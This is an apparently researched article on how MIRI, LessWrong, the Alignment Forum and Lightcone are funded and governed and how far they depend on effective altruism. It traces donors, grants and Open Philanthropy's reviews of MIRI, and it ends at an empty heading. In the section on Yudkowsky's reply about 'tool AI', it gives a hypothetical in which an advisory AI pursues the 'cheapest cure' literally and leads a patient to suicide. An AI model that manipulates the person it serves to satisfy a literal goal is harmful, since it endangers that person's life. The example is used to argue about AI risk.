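# How independent MIRI, LessWrong, Lightcone and the Alignment Forum are from effective altruism

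## The institutions and what independence means

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Lightcone Infrastructure are four American institutions in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. MIRI is a research and advocacy charity. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are websites, and Lightcone is the charity whose staff run them. All four grew out of the rationalist community, the people and institutions that formed around the writing of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the site LessWrong. "Rationalist" here refers to an interest in how people can form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, which members applied early on to the question of what a machine smarter than its makers would do.

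Effective altruism (EA) is a different movement, which took its name around 2011. Its members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, and the term also covers the organisations and funders they have built. Much of EA concerns global health and farmed animals. But many effective altruists came to think that AI might be the most important problem, and the two communities then began to share conferences, employees and donors. How independent the rationalist institutions remain depends a good deal on what "independent" means.

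### The institutions

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI (2025), until about 2022 it worked mainly on technical research into building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It now spends most of its effort warning about the danger of such AI. One team handles communications, and another works on governance and has drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI has since started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. Malo Bourgon is chief executive. MIRI is a US nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who own it.

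LessWrong is a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He and others at MIRI stopped maintaining it around 2012, and by 2016 it was close to dead, according to a funding application by Lightcone. Oliver Habryka rebuilt the software and relaunched the site in late 2017. His team runs and moderates it today, but MIRI, a separate charity, owns the lesswrong.com domain, according to the site's team page.

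The Alignment Forum, which Habryka's team opened in 2018, is a part of LessWrong for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). It shares LessWrong's software and staff.

Habryka's team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in October 2021. Besides the two sites, it runs Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley, which it rents out for revenue. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure describes itself as a registered 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities whose donors can deduct their gifts. Before gaining that status, the team was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) for years, and LessWrong's team page still describes the old arrangement.

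CFAR is a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning and decision-making techniques at residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025. Salamon is executive director again, and in its latest fundraising appeal CFAR reported one workshop in January 2026 and plans for another in September. It has its own venue at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. CFAR matters here mostly because it was Lightcone's legal home, so older grants and tax filings for Lightcone's work often carry CFAR's name.

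### From Moskovitz and Tuna to Coefficient Giving

The largest fortune associated with EA belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, recounts that Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* inspired them to give most of their money away, and that they started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. They have given more than $5 billion through it. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on others to find grants.

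GiveWell, a charity evaluator, first filled that role. In 2014 the partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures was named the Open Philanthropy Project, and in June 2017 Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation. GiveWell (2017) describes the two as separate in money, staff and governance, but with overlapping boards: Tuna chairs Open Philanthropy and sits on GiveWell's board, while GiveWell's chief executive sits on Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

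The couple supply the money, Good Ventures gives it, and Open Philanthropy's staff recommend where it should go. Open Philanthropy also directs money from other donors, which Coefficient Giving (2025) put at over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025. Good Ventures still accounts for most of the total.

The people and organizations in the chain can act separately, and a donor may be unwilling to fund a grantee that its adviser thinks well of. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on several grants to Lightcone, thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But Good Ventures decided to leave that broad area of work, and Rose wrote that Open Philanthropy therefore never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. Money can also reach a grantee outside the usual route. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping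 the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) credits a $10 million gift to Moskovitz by name and doesn't mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving.

Not every dollar from these people clearly counts as EA money. Coefficient Giving funds EA community work, but it also funds housing reform and malaria vaccines, causes with many supporters who have never heard of EA. Any measurement of EA's share needs an explicit rule for which donors to count.

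### Money, control, people and origin

An institution can have four kinds of tie to a movement or a donor:

- **Money:** who pays for the work.
- **Control:** who can appoint or dismiss the directors, veto a decision, foreclose on a building or evict the tenant.
- **People:** who works, sits on boards or evaluates grants on both sides.
- **Origin:** who founded the institution, and out of what.

An organization can fund itself and still depend on another. Suppose a chess club gets all its income from members' subscriptions but meets in a hall owned by a brewery, which can end the lease at a month's notice. The club's treasurer could truthfully call it self-supporting, but the club would still hesitate to campaign against beer because it could lose the hall.

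Outsiders most often miss ties of control. A donor who gives MIRI millions gets no vote in return. MIRI owns LessWrong's web address, though it gives Lightcone no large grants that would appear in a list of funders. Lightcone pays about $1 million a year in interest on Lighthaven's mortgage. The lender is a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the mortgage gives it a legal claim on the building that no ordinary donor has.

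Lightcone's board consists of Habryka and two directors he appointed, Matthew Graves and Daniel Kokotajlo. The bylaws on file with the State of California appear to make Habryka the sole member, with the power to remove the other two. When a LessWrong user pointed this out, Habryka replied that he had believed the other directors could dismiss him, and that he would fix the paperwork if they could not. Either way, no EA organisation can appoint Lightcone's directors.

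Personal ties are much more extensive. Habryka was once strategic director of the Centre for Effective Altruism's US branch and ran the movement's main conferences, EA Global, in 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2025 he was still helping to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaking fund. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator of its $2,652,500 grant to MIRI.

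Such closeness sometimes reduces funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant-recommendation programme funded mainly by Tallinn. Lightcone helped build the S-process, the software-supported procedure SFF uses to combine its evaluators' judgements. SFF has strict rules on when evaluators must recuse themselves, or withdraw from judging an applicant, because of a personal or professional tie. Lightcone reports that about half of the evaluators have historically had to recuse themselves from its applications, largely because they are friends with its staff, and that this substantially reduces the funding it receives.

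The institutions' origins lie mostly outside EA. MIRI is about a decade older than the movement's name. CFAR came out of MIRI. Salamon had worked there since 2008, and in 2011 she volunteered to tackle the trouble people had in thinking clearly about AI risk, according to a press account in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, even runs on software that Habryka's team wrote for LessWrong. Still, origin is probably the weakest guide to present dependence, because a founder's intentions in 2000 don't determine who pays salaries in 2026.

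### The exit test

The exit test is a simple way to judge an institution's financial independence by what would happen if a given funder stopped paying. That depends on the institution's reserves and who else might fund it, as well as on the funder's share of its income.

Lightcone has published enough to estimate how large a donor it could lose and stay open. In December 2025 it wanted about $2 million in donations to carry on as before through 2026, and Habryka expected to close the organisation and begin selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. If it raised exactly $2 million, it could lose a donor who had given $600,000 of that and stay open, though short of money. Losing a larger donor would close it unless others made up the difference.

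MIRI was in a much more comfortable position that month. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve, against a median budget of $8 million for 2026, so it could have run for about fifteen months with no income. It then received $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and MIRI says its reserves have roughly tripled. A very large gift makes an institution's income more concentrated, but for a few years it also makes the institution less vulnerable to losing any donor, including the one who gave it.

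An institution might pass this test easily and still be deferential, though. The test measures whether the institution would survive, and is little help in judging whether its leaders already adjust what they say or plan in the hope of more funding.

### Independence from a movement and from a donor

People who call an institution "independent of EA" may mean that it does not rely on the movement, or that no single rich person could cause it to fail. An institution can be independent in the first sense but not the second.

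Lightcone, for example, says that private individuals now provide most of its support and that SFF is the only large philanthropic foundation able to fund it. Tallinn is SFF's main funder, and his company is Lightcone's mortgage lender. Whether he is an effective altruist is debatable. If he isn't, Lightcone looks fairly free of EA money, but losing its EA funders has made him more important to it.

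The reverse is also possible. A charity with thousands of small donors, all effective altruists, could easily survive losing any one of them and still be in serious trouble if effective altruists in general changed their minds about the cause.

MIRI does not fit either description well, because it has many supporters but relies heavily on a few of them. It has had 4,872 contributors, according to its *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026. Open Philanthropy has given the most, $15.9 million. That is almost three times as much as the next largest contributor, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who has given $5.4 million. In the December 2025 fundraiser, about 350 people gave a total of $1.8 million. Moskovitz gave more than five times that sum a few weeks later.

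### Timeline

Most of these dates come from the institutions' own pages. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists the registration of lesswrong.com, and the 2017 cryptocurrency gift is in a newsletter from MIRI (2017). LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), an index page that editors have kept adding to, gives the dates for Lightcone's naming and Lighthaven's opening.

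| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | MIRI begins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| December 2008 | Registration of the lesswrong.com domain |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| 2011 | Moskovitz and Tuna start Good Ventures; effective altruism gets its name around this time |
| 2012 | CFAR opens |
| 2014 | GiveWell and Good Ventures name their partnership the Open Philanthropy Project |
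| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell |
| July 2017 | MIRI announces $1.01 million from an Ethereum investor, its largest gift to that date |
| Late 2017 | Habryka relaunches LessWrong |
| 2018 | The Alignment Forum opens |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy recommends $2,652,500 to MIRI over two years |
| 1 October 2021 | The LessWrong team becomes Lightcone Infrastructure |
| November 2022 | Lightcone buys the Berkeley hotel that becomes Lighthaven; the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses |
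| 30 September 2023 | Lighthaven opens for bookings |
| By the end of 2024 | Good Ventures withdraws from the area of work that includes Lightcone |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| December 2025 | MIRI holds its first fundraiser in six years; Lightcone appeals for $2 million |
| Early 2026 | Moskovitz gives MIRI $10 million |

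## The Singularity Institute before effective altruism, 2000 to 2012

MIRI had donors before effective altruism existed, which supports the case that it is independent of the movement. This is clearly true of the institute's first several years. It is less clear from about 2010, because some prospective donors were also following GiveWell.

The "Singularity" in MIRI's original name refers to a hypothetical point when machines smarter than people start designing still smarter machines, after which the future becomes very hard to predict.

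### The Atkinses and the plan to build AI

The institute's first money came from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In the 1990s many of them talked on the Extropians mailing list. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the group as techno-optimist libertarians and names Yudkowsky as a prominent member. According to *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Stoeckel joined the list at the end of 1998 and met her future husband, Brian Atkins, there. The couple and Yudkowsky incorporated the institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

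The institute's founders meant to build an AI. In 1999, the year before the founding, Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible" (*LIST: Singularitarians*, 1999). Two months before the founding, he announced a long document on how to build a "seed" AI, one that could improve itself (Yudkowsky, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, 2000). On its tax returns from 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI with benevolent goals.

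In April 2001 the institute gained tax-exempt status and began accepting donations, as Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*. In a longer announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he told readers of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technology, that the work covered seed AI and "goal architectures for benevolence". That July the institute launched Flare, a programming language to help build the AI, but cancelled the project in 2003. So the earliest donors were funding an attempt to create superhuman AI, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI asks donors to fund now.

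The Atkinses stopped giving to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in November 2002. Brian Atkins blamed personal financial trouble and said that he and Sabine still believed in the institute and would stay on its board. His message survives in a reply by Yudkowsky (2002), *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. Atkins assured readers that the donations in the institute's main fund were safe, and Yudkowsky held the research fellowship, so the couple had probably been paying for his work separately.

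This fits the institute's tax returns from 2002 to 2009, which Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong user with no connection to the institute, reviewed in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He noted that Yudkowsky received research grants instead of a salary until 2005, and that, according to the returns, none of this money came from public funds because Yudkowsky was an officer. How much the Atkinses gave is unknown. They are not on MIRI's list of top contributors, but that list includes only donors who want recognition.

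Their departure tested whether the institute could survive without them, and it did, though on very little money. In May 2004 it was trying to raise $10,000 for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and the first pledge was $2,000 from a supporter, Jason Joachim, according to Emerson (2004) in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article, puts the total raised in 2004 at $35,000. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible because the institute ended the year with about $32,000.

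### Peter Thiel

Tyler Emerson, who wrote the bulletin, had become executive director in March 2004. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations made between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. Other donors gave enough to claim the full match, so the institute, which had recently struggled to pay one salary, raised about $200,000 in two months.

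A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), the first draft of Reinhart's analysis, suspected that Thiel would not have given to an institute in Georgia, and argued that the interested donors were in Silicon Valley. This is an outsider's guess, but the timing supports it, since Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006.

According to the returns, the largest donors of 2007 were Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). Reinhart found that their gifts made up most of that year's donations. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* gives a higher figure for Thiel of $200,000, half of a matching fund announced in May 2007. The returns are better evidence, though both figures could be right if he paid some of the match later. The same profile says Thiel believed the Singularity was desirable as well as important, so he may have seen his gifts mainly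 as a way to bring about something good.

A matching grant also helped with a tax problem. To remain a public charity in the US, an organisation normally has to get a sufficient share of its support from the general public over several years. Gifts from one person count towards that share only up to 2% of total support. A charity with a few very large donors therefore needs many small ones, and the institute warned in one appeal that it was running short. Thiel's match gave small donors a reason to contribute, and their gifts made it easier for the institute to accept his.

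Reinhart concluded that Thiel and several others supplied most of the institute's revenue, though he had expected to find a broad base of small donors. He warned in his draft that the institute would have to cut services if it lost any major donor. It had less than a year's spending in reserve. In 2007 the institute was clearly independent of effective altruism, but it depended very heavily on Thiel. He or his foundation kept giving until 2015, and MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in total.

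### The Singularity Summits

In 2006 the institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first was at Stanford University, and later ones were in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began selling tickets and sponsorships.

The Summits soon made up a sizeable part of the institute's accounts. The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show $282,134 of programme income in 2011, or 30% of revenue, and Reinhart found that all such income up to 2009 had come from the Summit. But the 2007 Summit cost $101,577 to run, and Reinhart reported that costs rose every year alongside income. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute's staff described the conference as only slightly revenue-positive, so it probably didn't pay for much research.

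The Summits seem to have done more to keep wealthy technologists aware of the institute than to introduce it to its big donors. Reinhart thought that people who met at the Summits would give later, but he named none. Thiel helped to start the conference, so it can't have introduced him to the institute. Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, spoke at a Summit in Salt Lake City and helped to back a fundraising drive in 2011, but he could easily have learned of the institute through Thiel.

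Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced in December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. The institute's tax return for that year includes $332,324 from sales of assets. Some or all of that may have come from selling the Summit, but ProPublica's summary of the return does not itemise it.

### Donors who came through Yudkowsky's writing

Yudkowsky's essays brought the institute a different kind of supporter. He wrote first on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and then on LessWrong from 2009. The institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment. From February 2010 he also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. MIRI later asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the organization, and four named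 the story.

Reinhart's own case shows how a reader could become a donor. He began going through the institute's returns because he was thinking of paying for someone to attend one of its rationality camps. He had never given to the institute before, but by the end he was convinced he should give more than that. MIRI's donor list now credits a Brandon Reinhart with $50,050.

Most readers gave much less. In a comment on Reinhart's analysis, Louie Helm of the institute urged people to donate through its Facebook fundraising page, which had raised $9,606.01. But the number of medium-sized donors was growing. In the summer of 2011, about twenty backers jointly put up $125,000 for a matching drive. They included Zahra, Cartmell, Nosek and several LessWrong users, but not Thiel or Tallinn.

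### Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and the board

Tallinn's first recorded large gift dates from the winter before. MIRI (2010) announced on 21 December that he and Edwin Evans, who ran the mobile applications startup Quinly, would match up to $125,000 in donations until 20 January 2011. Donors met the target, and MIRI reported that the drive had raised $250,000 for the coming year. Staff estimated to GiveWell that the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, so the one-month drive covered roughly half of its annual spending.

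Tallinn's reasons seem to have been closer to MIRI's present concerns than Thiel's were. An appeal at the end of 2011, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, quotes him as saying that humans would cede their dominance to machines this century and had "only one shot at getting this transition right". The institute had been moving in the same direction, and in 2010 it expanded its official purpose to include improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. But it had not given up on building AI, and told GiveWell in February 2011 that it was laying the groundwork for a team to do so.

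Some of these donors also governed the institute. The Atkinses were directors while they were funding it. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, and its board changed considerably afterwards. A commenter on Reinhart's analysis wrote in 2011 that the board now consisted of Yudkowsky, the institute's president Michael Vassar, and three major recent donors. If that is right, donors held a majority. Evans later chaired the board for years and was still a member in 2024.

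### Revenue from 2000 to 2012

The table combines ProPublica's figures for 2010 to 2012 with the gifts Reinhart found in earlier returns and the institute's announcements. The 2009 amounts come from a reader's notes on that year's return.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Programme income | Named gifts and matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Brian and Sabine Atkins, amount unknown |
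| 2002 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The Atkinses stop in November |
| 2003 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
| 2004 | Unknown | About $35,000 (weak source) | Unknown | Joachim pledges $2,000 |
| 2005–2006 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Thiel, $100,000 match |
| 2007 | Unknown | At least $323,000 | Unknown | Thiel $125,000; Zahra $123,000; Cartmell $75,000 |
| 2008 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None found |
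| 2009 | At least $626,825 | $432,139 | $194,686 | None found |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | Tallinn and Evans open a $125,000 match in December |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | The Tallinn and Evans match closes in January; about twenty backers match $125,000 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | None found |

These sources are not enough to reconstruct total revenue for 2000 to 2008. ProPublica has no extracted figures for years before 2010, and Reinhart had no data for 2000 and 2001. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* does have a return for every year from 2000, so the figures are missing only from the summaries.

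Gifts from individual donors are harder to trace. MIRI's list of contributors gives only lifetime totals, so it doesn't show how much of Tallinn's $1,631,447 or Evans's $639,196 arrived before 2013. It also leaves out Zahra, one of the three largest donors of 2007. Any figure for one donor's share of funding before 2013 is therefore a guess, except perhaps for 2007.

### Which came first

GiveWell began in 2007. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, followed in 2009, and effective altruism got its name in 2011. The institute is seven years older than GiveWell and eleven years older than the name. The Atkinses' involvement had begun and ended, and Thiel had paid out his first match, before GiveWell opened. Tallinn's match is less clearly separate from the movement, because it came after both organisations had started, though before the movement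 had its name.

The claim is weaker if it is about money. The institute took in about $3.5 million from 2010 to 2012, almost certainly more than in its first seven years combined. So most of its early money arrived after the movement had begun to form.

The Singularity Institute's large donors who can be named came through technology, transhumanism or Yudkowsky's writing rather than effective altruism. Neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can funded the institute. GiveWell was recommending mainly global health charities, and Giving What We Can concentrated on poverty in poor countries. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained publicly why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute.

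The two audiences had begun to mix by the middle of 2010. That June, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that several followers had asked GiveWell what it thought of giving to the institute. The same month, the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published a call for a network of people who would donate to the institute and similar charities and advise one another on careers. When the institute announced Tallinn's match that December, it appealed to readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", by which it meant doing the most expected good per dollar, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. Tallinn corresponded with Karnofsky about the institute's work in May and June 2011.

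None of this identifies the first person to give to both sides. During the summer 2011 drive, one LessWrong user wondered whether malaria nets would be a better use of the money, and another planned to give to VillageReach, a health charity that GiveWell recommended. These people were at least choosing between the same causes. MIRI's list also includes Brian Tomasik, an early effective altruist known for his essays on reducing suffering, who has given $26,010, but it gives no dates for his donations. The first shared donors were probably individuals who gave modest sums, starting around 2010 or 2011.

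Ideas also moved in both directions between the groups. GiveWell's 2010 post said its author knew of the institute's work from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar. The author was interested in that community partly because so many of its members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible.

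## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2012 to 2020

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, wrote that donors would probably do more for MIRI's cause by not giving to MIRI. But between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI about $14.8 million in five grants, and by 2020 it was covering more than half of MIRI's budget.

### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell. In June 2010 he had written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks, but that he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 he explained why in a long post on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. According to the Alignment Forum page *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the most upvoted article in LessWrong's history.

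The institute hoped to develop a theory of how to make a superhuman AI "Friendly". Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that such an AI would be extremely dangerous even if the theory looked perfect. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory. His reasons were that the formal definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world, and nobody could find out by experiment before switching it on.

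Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool works out the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" instead carries out the best action itself. He believed even a very powerful AI could run as a tool, and that people could use it to test their ideas about Friendliness. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming that advanced AI would be an agent.

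Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised software might transform the world before general AI arrived, and make any theory written in 2012 useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet. He thought it was more likely to do harm than good, but far more likely to have no effect.

He also criticised the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements, and its best-known backers, Thiel and Kurzweil, seemed to him to disagree with its views on AI. He thought its staff believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational. They published little research and spent much of their time on LessWrong and rationality training. The 2009 theft had cost the institute 22% of that year's budget, which he considered a major failure of hiring or financial controls. Many supporters told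 him that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected that argument and suggested that donors worried about existential risk put their money in a fund until they found a better opportunity.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky added that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that it had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it.

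Muehlhauser defended the time spent on LessWrong and the Summits. He argued that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of very good mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to build a community to get either.

Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a tool would pose mostly the same technical problems as an agent and need the same specialists to solve them. To give useful advice, it would have to model the user and predict the effect of each possible answer. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool, since cars adjust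 their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought it was enough that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the institute compared well with the few other groups working on that risk. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations.

### From critic to funder

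The institute changed in the direction he wanted. It separated rationality training into CFAR, gave up the Summit, and in 2013 took the name MIRI and turned to full-time technical research. His post can't be the whole reason, since he mentioned in it that the institute was already spinning off the training group. He gave the institute none of GiveWell's money, so any influence he had didn't come from funding.

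MIRI also helped to bring about the programme that later supported it. The two sides kept talking, and a transcript from January 2014 survives as *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Open Philanthropy later wrote that its conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which eventually became one of its focus areas. Open Philanthropy came to accept something like Muehlhauser's comparison. One of its reasons for funding MIRI in 2016 was that so few organisations worked on AI risk full-time.

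### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, $500,000 over one year, after an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the grant to August 2016.

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, led the investigation, and his colleague Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. Both already had ties to MIRI. According to Muehlhauser in 2012, Dewey had been a MIRI research associate, and Beckstead and Paul Christiano had helped him outline a paper on AI risk. Christiano, who was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of the investigation, had also collaborated with MIRI on research. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff partly to avoid a conflict of interest.

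MIRI submitted five results from its "Agent Foundations" programme, which studied in very abstract terms how a reliable AI should reason. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, nobody knows a sufficiently remote digit of pi, but it seems reasonable to give each possible value a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this because the digit is fixed, so each value must have a probability of zero or one.

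Each of the four written papers was read by two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

The reviewers found the work competent but mostly unexciting. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer complained that a method for assigning probabilities was impossibly slow and didn't show how good its answer was at any given moment. A paper on software that reasons about its own proofs got a much better outside review, which estimated that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. But the advisers who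 read the paper doubted that advanced AI would work by proving theorems, so they doubted that the problems it studied would matter much for safety.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its programme and, with less confidence, that the programme had little potential to reduce the risk. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

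Before the reviews, Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, had given a 60% chance that outside reviewers would rate one of the papers "meh". Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that two of the papers were not compelling on their own, and said their value was in leading to logical induction. He accepted that the methods were slow, but said MIRI was looking for a theory of good reasoning, not a practical algorithm. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a superhuman AI safe without understanding the principles behind its reasoning. MIRI's staff were surprised that the decision depended so heavily on reviews of individual papers, and Open Philanthropy's staff had not expected that reaction.

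### The first grant and the renewal

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have met most of its funding needs. It chose a third of the annual amount, partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI was among the first to explain in detail the problem of giving an AI the right values, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI might also attract new researchers to the field, and the evaluators admitted that they could be wrong about its research. But they also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

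Open Philanthropy, MIRI's main prospective funder, also wrote that it considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community, and listed their shared values as a point in MIRI's favour. It held this view by 2016, although MIRI's origins may lie outside the movement.

MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date and its second-largest contribution of any kind.

The renewal came in October 2017 and was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher, whom it doesn't name, had written a very positive review of logical induction, a result most of the 2016 reviewers never saw. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a big one would look like a special endorsement. Its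 advisers were still sceptical on balance. The case was stronger only because there was now better support for the view that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

In June 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $150,000 for a separate project, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018). MIRI used it to pay programmers and other technical people while they retrained for work on AI risk. Claire Zabel was the grant investigator.

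### Grants by committee

Open Philanthropy used a different procedure for the next two grants. It had found it hard to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the EA community, so it set up a small committee of its own staff and outside advisers. The members read material from the grantees, discussed it, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the grants were the averages of these proposals. If three members proposed giving MIRI $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it would get $3 million. A single member could therefore raise a grant considerably but could not veto it.

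The February 2019 grant reached $2,652,500 over two years after an addition that November. The 2020 grant was almost three times as large, at $7,703,750 over two years. For both, Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. Together, the two grants make up 70% of the money it granted MIRI. It explained the 2020 grant, its largest, in a few sentences, though it had written at great length about its smallest general grant. It acknowledged that it was giving these organisations less oversight than it wanted, and that other donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

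Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's grantmaking and was originally going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 money, according to MIRI (2020). Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders replaced his share and MIRI received the full amount. Those funders were probably not Moskovitz and Tuna, because Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) still lists only $6,243,750, which is the total without Delo's share.

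### The total and the share of MIRI's budget

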